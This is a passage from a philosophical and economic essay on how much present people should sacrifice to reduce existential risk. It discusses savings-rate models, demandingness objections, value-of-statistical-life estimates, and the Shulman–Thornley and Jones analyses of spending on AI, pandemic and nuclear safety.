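One objection is that the same reasoning leads to an absurd result, because nearly any cause could claim priority by asserting a tiny effect on a vast future. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* raises a related worry, that people might keep making sacrifices for as long as they discover "ever vaster possible tomorrows". One reply is that the accessible universe is finite, so there must be a largest possible future. But this does little to ease the worry, because the largest future in Newberry's scenarios already contains 10⁴⁵ lives.

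Bostrom argued that humanity's long-term potential matters most and that some actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount, and concluded that reducing existential risk should determine what people do. Beckstead objects that this conclusion does not follow, because other actions might protect or increase that potential even more. He therefore replaces "reduce existential risk" with "improve the development trajectory". He considers the new conclusion strictly more plausible, since it covers everything the old one did and leaves open which kind of project is best.

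Bostrom replied that one could keep weakening a principle until it meant only "do what is best", and would then have achieved "perfect sterility". He argued that existential risk is a useful target if likely futures are mostly either very good or very bad, with few in between. Extinction supports this empirical claim well, because humanity either survives or does not. But the quality of a surviving civilisation could vary by degrees, and Bostrom accepted that the more it does, the less useful the concept becomes.

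The argument's generality does not refute it, because it is not absurd to conclude that better values might matter as much as survival. But it does rule out one common defence of safety over other long-term projects, which appeals to the size of the future. The value of the whole future multiplies both a 1% enhancement and a 1% increase in the chance of survival, so it cancels when we compare them. Raising the expected number of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ therefore gives no reason to prefer pandemic preparedness to constitutional reform. It strengthens the case for both equally against bednets and against a one-year head start. High risk in later centuries does not favour either project, since later extinction would end the benefits of a better institution and of an earlier escape from extinction alike.

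Safety work and social reforms differ in how well they pass the test. Ord points out that extinction is permanent by definition, whereas people in later centuries may undo a better law or a moral reform, or would have introduced it themselves. Safety work can also make little lasting difference if another government would have taken the same precaution a few years later. But its advocates can at least name the catastrophe they hope to prevent and describe how it would happen.

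Beckstead thinks that the difficulty of predicting trajectory changes favours broad work, such as improving education, science and political systems, which might do good in unforeseen ways. One of his examples is the life of Jesus, whose lasting effects nobody could have predicted. Yet unpredictability is a weak reason to expect good effects. The writings of Marx, another of his examples, had lasting consequences, and their readers still disagree about whether these were good or bad. Beckstead acknowledges that both targeted and broad work are speculative, because targeted plans can fail at any of many steps and broad ones depend on guesses about ripple effects. The best alternatives to safety work are therefore likely to involve specific decisions that will be hard to reverse, where we can tell in advance which outcome would be worse.

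## How much sacrifice can the future demand of people alive now?

Economists met this question long before longtermists did, because their standard model of growth can imply that people should save nearly everything. Dasgupta (2006) used this result against Stern's climate review in *Accounting for well-being*. He applied Stern's ethical assumptions, a pure time preference (*δ*) of 0.1% a year and an elasticity of marginal utility (*η*) of 1, to an economy in which investment earns 4% a year, and found that people there ought to save 97.5% of their income. He called this "patently absurd", as Britain was saving about 15%.

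### The best savings rate

*Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta, 2008) models a society whose stock of wealth, including machines, skills and ecosystems, earns a constant return *r*. The population is constant, everybody in a generation is equally rich, and technology improves only if someone invests in it.

Under the best plan, a unit saved does exactly as much good as a unit consumed, so the discount rate in the Ramsey formula equals the return: *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. Consumption therefore grows at the rate *g* = (*r* − *δ*)/*η*. Wealth must grow at the same rate, which means saving *g* times the stock of wealth each year out of an output of *r* times that stock. The share of output saved is

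*s* = *g*/*r* = (*r* − *δ*)/(*ηr*).

The table applies the formula to a 4% return. The last column shows how long it takes for annual consumption to reach the level the first generation could have sustained forever if nobody had saved.

| *δ* | *η* | Share of output saved | Years of lower consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% | 95 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 32% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 24% | 29 |
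| 1% | 1 | 75% | 46 |
| 1% | 2 | 37.5% | 31 |

Dasgupta accepts a *δ* close to zero, although people who cite the 97.5% figure often use it to argue for discounting future welfare. He objects to an *η* of 1, which treats a doubling of consumption as equally valuable for rich and poor, and would consider values from 2 to 4. Pure time preference is a clumsy alternative, because with *η* at 1, bringing saving down to 15% would require a *δ* of 3.4% a year. At that rate, a person's welfare counts half as much for every twenty years further in the future it lies.

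People who adopt a higher *η* to escape heavy duties to their rich descendants take on even heavier duties to the poor of today, as Mogensen points out in *Moral demands and the far future*. Dasgupta compares two people who consume $36,000 and $360 a year. If *η* is 2, halving the richer person's consumption is no worse than cutting the poorer person's by 1%. If *η* is 3, cutting the richer person's consumption by 93% is only as bad as that 1% cut.

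Raising *η* also does nothing to limit sacrifices for existential safety, since it lowers the value of later goods and not of later lives.

The model itself is open to dispute. The economist Brad DeLong replied, in remarks that Econlib reproduced, that output in the model is much broader than reported GDP, and that a society consuming 77.5% of output is far from absurd. That figure follows if technical progress supplies three points of the 3.9% annual growth without any saving, so that saving has to supply only 0.9. Dasgupta answers that somebody pays for the research and schooling behind that progress, and he counts both as investment. DeLong agreed with him that Stern should have tried other values of *η*. Growth that required no saving would certainly lower the model's savings rate, but a rate that starts near 100% can fall a long way and still look excessive. Mogensen cites a reading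 of James Mirrlees's more realistic 1967 model that implies people should save up to half their net income.

### A discount or a limit?

Arrow's conclusion was the opposite of Dasgupta's. In *Intergenerational equity and the rate of discount in long-term social investment* (1995), he imagines a world where all goods perish, so nobody can save. Then the first generation alone gets a chance to invest, and each unit of income it gives up yields a small income forever. If the future is infinite and all welfare counts equally, any sacrifice short of everything is too small. The required sacrifice can still be large if the future is finite. If each unit yields a hundredth of a unit a year, *η* is 1 and humanity can expect a thousand more years, people in the first year should give up about 90% of their income.

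Arrow called savings rates of two thirds or more an "incredible and unacceptable strain" and inferred, very tentatively, that *δ* should be about 1%. This is too low to solve his problem, because with a 4% return and his *η* of 1.5, it lowers the savings rate only from 67% to 50%.

The environmental philosopher Ernest Partridge lists the appeal to excessive sacrifice among six arguments for discounting that Parfit rejected. Parfit's own answer is to limit how much we must sacrifice and leave later welfare undiscounted, which gives different results from Arrow's when the choice requires no sacrifice from us. Suppose a government can bury toxic waste at either of two sites for the same price. One will leak in a century and kill ten people, and the other will leak in six centuries and kill a thousand. At 1% a year, the thousand deaths count for less than the ten, so discounting favours the second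 site, while a limit on sacrifice gives no reason to choose it.

Parfit's reply leaves the size of the limit open. Arrow proposed setting it by having each generation give equal weight to all later ones and extra weight to itself. Because each generation also expects its successors to favour themselves, people save as if they discounted the whole future, even though each generation would like all later ones to be treated alike. Dasgupta objects that a person may favour herself in private life, but a public official who does so when making policy is being self-indulgent. Officials should not protect their own comfort, but this objection does not settle what citizens may keep. If citizens are entitled to keep something for themselves, a government that taxed it away for posterity would be ignoring that entitlement.

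In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls derived a limit from fairness between generations. He asked what savings rule people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to. They would want a rule that they also wished earlier generations had followed. Poor societies would save little and richer ones more, until just institutions were secure. After that, each generation would only have to preserve what it inherited. Rawls needed this separate "just savings" principle because his usual rule, which gives priority to the worst off, would forbid saving whenever later people will be richer. In Dasgupta's model, that priority corresponds to an infinite *η* and a savings rate of zero.

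Rawls's principle plausibly includes some duty to prevent existential catastrophe, since extinction would end the institutions each generation is supposed to hand on. But the duty doesn't grow with the number of people who might live later. A society that expected ten more generations would owe its successors about as much care as one that expected ten million. Longtermists will see this as a serious omission, but readers who find a 97.5% savings rate absurd may see it as the principle's main attraction.

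### How much may people favour themselves?

Philosophers have mostly discussed excessive moral demands in connection with poverty. Utilitarianism seems to require people in rich countries to give until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped the recipients. Mogensen argues that this view is out of date, because a utilitarian who accepts the argument from the size of the future should give to projects that improve the future, even if that means neglecting the poor. He does not think this depends on the total view. Suppose a trillion people will ever live, each with a lifetime welfare of 10, and a donor can cure 1,000 people whose welfare would otherwise be zero. Even someone who cares only about average welfare should prefer any chance better than 1 in 9 million of making the last 900 billion lives 1% better to curing the 1,000.

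The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed the best-known limit, which is that you may give your own interests *k* times the weight of a stranger's. Suppose that spending $1,000 on yourself gives you a benefit worth one ten-thousandth of a life. The table shows the smallest *k* that would let you keep the money, given the costs per life from earlier sections.

| What the $1,000 could fund | Expected lives saved | Smallest *k* |
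|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.24 | 2,400 |
| AI safety, if total risk stays at 20% per century | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| AI safety, with 10¹⁴ future lives | 1,000 | 10 million |
| AI safety, with 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Mogensen shows that weights this large have repugnant consequences in other cases. A person with a weight of *k* need not accept a risk of death above *n*/*k* to save *n* people for certain. If *k* is 10 million, you could refuse to take a 1 in 5,000 risk of death to save a thousand people. If *k* is 10¹⁷, you could refuse to save everyone alive if it meant driving more than about forty miles.

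The second row supports a claim in *High risk, low reward* that if existential risk stays high, morality demands less of us on behalf of the future. Humanity may not survive to enjoy what we save for it, so a utilitarian might do better to help people now. Thorstad presents this as good news for utilitarians, but it gives donors little relief, because the duty to future generations is still about as demanding as the duty to the poor, which many people already found excessive.

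The point also applies much less to ordinary saving than to safety. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year. Replacing Stern's 0.1% with that figure lowers the best savings rate only from 97.5% to 94.4%, because the 4% return on saving is still much larger than the annual risk. Halving the savings rate would require a risk of about 2% a year, which would give humanity a one in seven chance of surviving the century.

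Mogensen thinks other familiar limits on sacrifice work no better. Elizabeth Ashford, who defends utilitarianism, attributes its heavy demands to the state of the world, which she describes as a constant emergency. But in Dasgupta's model there is no emergency. Everybody is equally rich, and the demand for sacrifice arises because investment is productive.

Liam Murphy and others hold that people owe only their fair share, meaning what they would have to give if everyone gave. This would greatly reduce what each rich person owes the poor, but it would increase what we owe future generations. We have less reason to make sacrifices for our successors if they will squander what we save or take reckless risks, so assuming that they will do their part makes our own share larger. Our share also doesn't shrink because earlier generations did too little, since Murphy's rule is meant to spare us only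 from doing what others could still do themselves.

Mogensen's argument about fair shares is less convincing when applied to people alive at the same time. If everyone alive contributed to existential safety, the best opportunities would soon run out. One per cent of the world's output would be about ten thousand times what Ord thought the world was spending on existential safety in 2020. Each person's fair share could therefore be quite small, even if a lone donor faced an almost unlimited demand.

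A simple cap, such as a tenth of one's income, also avoids Scheffler's problem, because it doesn't require anyone to give their own interests as much weight as those of ten million strangers. But a cap determines only how much a person gives. Someone who had to spend that amount where it did the most good would still give all of it to the future and none to people who are poor today.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

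So far the demands have come from utilitarianism, which many people reject. Greaves and MacAskill argue from two premises that these people should accept much the same duties.

1. If the difference in value between the options is very great, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal cost is comparatively minor, then people ought to choose an option close to the best.

2. The most important decisions today meet all three conditions.

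It follows that people ought to choose an option close to the best in these decisions. If strong longtermism is right about which options are best, they ought to choose one close to the best for the far future.

The first premise is modest, since it allows that some acts are always wrong, perhaps torture, and others always permissible, perhaps saving one's own child. Greaves and MacAskill support it with the example of war, when people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. They compare the premise to Peter Singer's principle, from his 1972 argument for famine relief, that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

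Greaves and MacAskill support the second premise mainly with the cases of donors who have already decided how much to give and graduates who are choosing between useful careers. These people give up little by switching causes. The premise is less secure when someone is deciding how much to give in total, or when a society is deciding how much to spend. Greaves and MacAskill concede this, but argue that even if there is an absolute cap on sacrifice, society and nearly everyone in rich countries are far below it. That reason to do more now applies equally whether the cap is 2% or 50%.

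The second premise wrongly counts the donor's loss instead of the loss to people the donor would otherwise have helped. A donor who moves $4,100 from bednets to AI safety loses nothing, but on average one more person dies of malaria. Greaves and MacAskill can reply that failing to save someone doesn't violate a constraint the way killing does. Most people would agree, but some gifts to the poor may be owed to them. A rich country that has injured a poor one owes it compensation, and can't discharge that debt by paying for somebody else's safety. Thorstad notes that some readers will think it flatly wrong to take money from fighting racial injustice or global poverty to help distant generations.

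Utilitarians used to have a good reply to the complaint that their theory demands too much. They could say that rival theories demand more of the poor, who must accept hunger and malaria so that the rich can keep their money. Mogensen thinks that a focus on the future destroys this reply. Utilitarians with that focus would themselves leave the poor without help. Most of the people they do it for would otherwise never exist, so it is hard to say that neglecting the future burdens those people. He finds utilitarianism less plausible as a result.

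Responsibility for the danger may matter too. Dasgupta argues that the rich world can owe more to future victims of climate change than to today's poor, because it is helping to cause climate change and is only partly to blame for present poverty. He admits the argument is not airtight. If it applies to existential risk, those who build dangerous weapons, pathogens or AI systems would have the heaviest duties, and there would be no special reason to pay for asteroid defence.

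### Small claims and large ones

Some philosophers accept that stakes matter but deny that we can measure them by adding up small benefits to many people. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought we should free him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

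Anyone who applies this to existential safety has to decide what counts as a small claim. A future person stands to lose a whole life, as much as a child with malaria would. But a billion dollars spent on AI safety gives each future person only a 1 in 100,000 chance of benefiting. On views that compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, that claim is tiny, and the fact that 10¹⁴ people share it doesn't make it stronger.

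Greaves and MacAskill reply that this would excuse too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or cut their carbon emissions. People clearly have a duty in at least some of these cases, and the size of the total stakes is the natural explanation. But they acknowledge that none of these examples requires anyone to give up a chance to save many identified people. A soldier who left a burning orphanage to join his regiment would be a closer parallel, and it's much less obvious that he would be doing the right thing.

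Bednets don't fit the identified-victim model perfectly either. Nobody knows which children a net will save, and each child who sleeps under one gets only a somewhat better chance of survival. So the difference between the two prospects is smaller than the phrase "a child's life" suggests, though it still favours the child.

A second objection is that future people have no claim on us to be created. *Staking our future* (Mogensen 2019) considers a woman who could wait and conceive a happier child. Waiting might be better without being obligatory, and the same might be true of ensuring a long future for humanity. Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who will be born, yet governments clearly ought to act on climate change. The comparison is only partly apt, because people who think we must not leave our successors a ruined planet care about how those successors will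 live, and can consistently deny that we have a duty to ensure there are any.

### Imposing losses on other people

A person who gives away her own savings consents to the loss, but a government that accepts the same arithmetic could be tempted to act without consent, by taxing people heavily, restricting their freedom or killing them. Singer warned in 2021 that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern could seem to justify almost anything that improved the odds of survival. He pointed out that Marx had not foreseen what Lenin and Stalin would do in the name of a glorious future, though he did not accuse longtermists of wanting atrocities. The philosopher Émile Torres has gone further, calling longtermism a dangerous ideology.

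Torres uses an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the American president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is, so the president must decide whether to destroy the whole country. Even on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, removing the danger is worth 100 million lives in expectation, more than Germany's population of about 84 million.

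The calculation in this example leaves out the attack's other effects. A nuclear attack on Germany would surely raise the chance of a wider war and of the collapse of international cooperation, and if these raised existential risk by more than one in a million, the attack would make humanity less safe. Atrocities usually have bad effects that their planners ignore. Greaves and MacAskill argue similarly that even if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy, France could have become a democracy without the Terror. They think there is nearly always some other way to achieve a similar long-term good. However, this reply depends on the facts, and a frightened government may believe that its own case is an exception.

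Their other reply is that the stakes-sensitivity argument doesn't apply to constraints on serious harm, because these are absolute or close to it. But if they are only close to absolute, high enough stakes could still override them. Many people who oppose killing one innocent person to save five would allow it to save a million. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a murder that lowered existential risk by one in 100 million would save a million lives in expectation, enough to meet that threshold. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, almost any threshold could be met.

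Greaves and MacAskill add that a good expected outcome isn't enough to justify breaking such a constraint, and the position needs a requirement like this to be safe. One version would count a life towards the threshold only if it would almost certainly be lost otherwise and the act would almost certainly save it. The president could then destroy a city to stop a weapon that was certain to kill everyone, but he could not kill anyone for a one in a million chance of saving everyone. A longtermist can accept this rule and still hold that small chances should guide donations, because redirecting a gift doesn't violate anybody's rights. The rule would still let a government cut foreign aid to pay for safety, which is a much more likely way for today's poor to be harmed.

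## How much safety would present people buy for their own sake?

Taxing people to pay for existential safety demands little of them if they would gladly buy that safety for themselves. Most existential catastrophes would kill people who are alive now, which is a reason to prevent them even if nobody would be born later. This reason depends on neither the total view nor an estimate of the number of future people, but relying on it alone changes which disasters matter most. Parfit thought that going from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone was far worse than going from peace to the first war. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* notes that this ranking reverses if only the present generation counts. The first war would kill about eight billion people, and the second only eighty million more.

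### The price of a small risk

Economists put a price on safety with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures what people pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives. Researchers estimate it by asking people, or by observing how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs and how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets.

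The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths among 340 million Americans. Even at a lower, rounder value of $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or about 12% of a year's national output. A cut of one in a million is worth $3.4 billion, or $10 per person.

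Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. A reduction of that size would be worth $34 billion to Americans alive today. Worldwide, it would save 80,000 living people in expectation, at $12,500 each, if the catastrophe would otherwise come soon. Bednets save a life for about a third of that. AI safety can therefore be an excellent purchase for Americans who want to protect themselves, even though a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible would save more by buying bednets.

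The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis reached a similar conclusion by counting years of life. If all 7.6 billion people then alive had died at once, they would have lost about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed an extinction risk of 1% over the century, spread evenly, and a programme that would remove a hundredth of it for $1 billion a year. After allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, he estimated that a year of the programme would save about 330,000 years of life. His mean cost was $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. (Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is higher because the cost per year becomes very large in the cases where the money achieves little.)

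Lewis thought this was good value compared with health care in rich countries, but probably not the best use of money on a person-affecting view. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. He added that if only people alive now count, a catastrophe late in the century matters less, because many of them will have died of other causes by then.

More optimistic assumptions put safety ahead. *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* suggests that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, which would save living people 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, shrinking the advantage to less than a factor of two. At Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, a percentage point costs $1 trillion. Someone who cares only about living people would choose safety over bednets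 at $10 billion a point but not at $1 trillion, and nobody has evidence that clearly favours either estimate.

### A programme for the United States

Governments ask whether a policy is worth more to their citizens than it costs. They do not have to find the cheapest way to save a life anywhere in the world. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that much more spending on safety would pass this cost-benefit test.

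They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, they combine a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war into a total risk of about 17%. The nuclear figure is fifty times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, because a war can kill billions without preventing recovery. If the risk is the same in every decade, the next decade's risk is 1.85%. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of being killed in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

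Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. The items they list add up to about $320 billion, more than 90% of it for pandemic defence. The pandemic money would pay for protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their calculation. Nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, would also get up to $10 billion.

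They assume the whole programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range when they did the calculation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then suppose the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

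Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which by itself raises the benefit-cost ratio above 5. With $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio rises above 20.

The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad strike about once a century, the annual risk is 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. The frequency is based on only one or two cases, but that is still much firmer evidence than a forecast of an event that has never happened.

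Shulman and Thornley argue that people have not already bought safety, even if it is a bargain, because it is a public good for individuals as well as for countries. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk also makes people discount the future more heavily, so a greater danger weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. This effect seems minor for a ten-year programme. An extinction risk of 0.2% a year lowers the value of a benefit ten years away by only about 2%, far less than a 7% annual discount rate does, and the programme is still worth its cost at that rate.

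### Jones's model of AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had earlier modelled whether to continue developing AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that development will continue and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He begins with Covid, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response. Many experts think the mortality risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

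Jones admits the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount. People could also protect themselves from Covid by staying at home, whereas one person's spending on AI safety barely changes her own risk. But the comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a danger they believe in. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year.

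In his model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and safety for *T* years, and then a single catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If everyone together spends *X* years' worth of GDP on safety, the probability of the catastrophe is

*δ*(*X*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*X*].

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that one full year of GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets *δ*₀ at 1%, *φ* and *ξ* at one half, and *T* at ten years. It gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the model's optimal spending when one assumption changes at a time.

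| Assumption | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Catastrophe due in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
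| Some weight on one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, because the danger was small or money did little to reduce it. If the initial risk is only 0.1% and the other inputs keep their baseline values, optimal spending is also zero.

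These shares look too high given Jones's own inputs. In the baseline, removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP to people alive now. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a benefit worth 0.3 of a year's GDP. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would return only about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Yet the model's optimal spending is 1.58 years' GDP over the decade. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income over ten years but sets the value of a life as a multiple of one year's consumption, which makes the benefits ten times too large relative to the costs.

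A risk ten times as high would exactly make up for this. The 15.8% then follows from a 10% chance of catastrophe within the decade, and the 8.3% from a 5% chance. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of the existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who thinks the risk over the next ten years is this high can still accept his conclusion that present people should spend a large share of GDP on their own safety. At the 1% risk he uses, the conclusion holds only if spending is much more effective than he assumes.

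### How much do the inputs matter?

The two studies disagree about how much spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's GDP. On Jones's baseline assumptions, that sum would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a benefit worth $160 billion to Americans at $10 million per life. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of 0.1 to 0.5 points, 20 to 100 times as large. Their estimate covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, but this accounts for little of the difference.

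Neither assumption is based on measurement. Jones picks round numbers and varies them. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible worlds that together reflect our uncertainty about our own, and to judge whether their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it probably is for someone who accepts their estimate of the danger, because the measures would then need to prevent only about one catastrophe in twenty.

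The estimate of the danger matters for the same reason. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the programme must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. That is a thirtieth of the danger if the risk for the decade is 1.85%, as they estimate, but nearly two thirds if the risk is 0.1%. It is hard to believe that any list of policies could remove that much. They mention several reasons why their figure might be too high for this decade. The worst dangers from AI and engineered pathogens may be more than ten years away, and some scientists doubt that a nuclear war would cool the climate enough to starve billions of people.

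Applying the value of a statistical life to such a large danger is also doubtful. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk cannot pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, because she doesn't have the money. Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the cut in risk therefore exaggerates what people would pay for large cuts. The method is more reasonable for a cut of 0.1 percentage points, where it gives $10,000 per person, which could be spread over a decade.

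The multiplication also counts only what people would pay for their own survival, and most of them would pay more to save their children and friends as well. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) goes much further. It argues that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth, because the harm grows without limit as destruction approaches 100%. Cost-benefit analysis would then fail for global ruin. But if the harm is infinite, any chance of ruin, however small, outweighs every finite benefit, which is fanaticism again. The paper also attributes the infinite harm to the loss of the future, so it can't support a case that is meant not to depend on future people.

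### Why a democracy might stop there

Shulman and Thornley think that governments should fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, and that longtermists should not press for more. Their main reason is that the argument from the size of the future could justify measures that a democracy could not sustain, such as sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, or large salaries for scientists who agree to give up slightly risky research. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for these, and voters would soon remove a government that did so. A policy based on what citizens will pay for their own safety would cost much less, and everybody can support it.

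They also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because both policies include the best measures and further measures add less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

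The claim about existential risk is weaker than the case for the programme itself. On their central estimate, the programme lowers the decade's risk of global catastrophe from 1.85% to 1.35%, so nearly three quarters of the risk remains. The longtermist policy would do little better only if the remaining risk is very hard to reduce however much is spent, and they don't estimate how hard it is. For someone who expects 10¹⁴ future lives, removing even the last quarter of a percentage point of risk in the pathogen example would save 250 billion lives in expectation.

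Some projects do almost nothing for people alive now. A refuge, for example, would save only a few of them, but its occupants could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens want them for moral reasons, much as people pay to preserve a wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they told participants to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

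The proposal also relies on cost-benefit analysis being normal practice in American government, and one agency has since moved away from it. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution while it looked for other methods. The agency had used a value of about $11.7 million per life, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*, but objected that the dollar figures suggested more certainty than the evidence allowed. An official who accepts that objection for air pollution, which researchers have studied for decades, is unlikely to trust an estimate of the chance that AI kills five billion people.

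### Where the two cases part

The three projects that Greaves and MacAskill compared with bednets show that a project's value depends heavily on how much it cuts risk. The table shows the value of each cut at $10 million per life, first for the 340 million Americans alive now and then for 10¹⁴ future people.

| Spending | Cut in risk | Value to living Americans | Value to future people |
|---|---|---|---|
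| Safety of advanced AI ($1 billion) | 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $10,000 trillion |
| Health systems against pandemics ($250 billion) | 1 in 2.2 million | $1.5 billion | $450 trillion |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids ($1.2 billion) | 1 in 300 billion | $11,000 | $3.3 billion |

If the AI project's estimated effect is right, Americans should want it for their own sake. Strengthening health systems would cost $250 billion, but the resulting cut in extinction risk is worth only $1.5 billion to them. They would pay only $11,000 in total for the asteroid search. As protection against extinction, these two projects are worth their cost only if future people count.

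Present people would also give up less for safety as the world became safer, because less risk would be left to remove. The value of removing that risk for the whole future need not fall in the same way. In the constant-risk model, removing this century's risk is worth one century of human life, however small the risk was. The next table compares the value to present people with the value to the whole future, assuming eight billion people alive now, ten billion lives per century and a catastrophe that would otherwise come soon.

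| Risk removed | Most that living Americans would pay | Living people saved, worldwide | Lives gained over the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $34 trillion | 80 million | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | $3.4 trillion | 8 million | 10 billion |
| 0.01% | $340 billion | 800,000 | 10 billion |
| One in a million | $3.4 billion | 8,000 | 10 billion |

If the risk is 1%, the interests of living people already justify more spending than any government has proposed, and counting future people mostly strengthens that case. If the risk is one in a million, Americans would pay at most $10 each to eliminate it. A government that wanted to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it would have to justify nearly all of that by the interests of people not yet born.

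## Is more safety worth a delay in life-saving technology?

People alive today have good reason to make sacrifices for their own safety, but sometimes making them safer means that other people die. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and stop ageing, slowing it down to make it safer would leave people to die who could have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age.

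### Speed and safety for people alive now

In 2003, Bostrom argued that someone who counts every possible future life should put safety far ahead of speed. He then asked what follows for someone who counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. This group includes almost nobody who has not yet been conceived, because different choices lead to different people being born.

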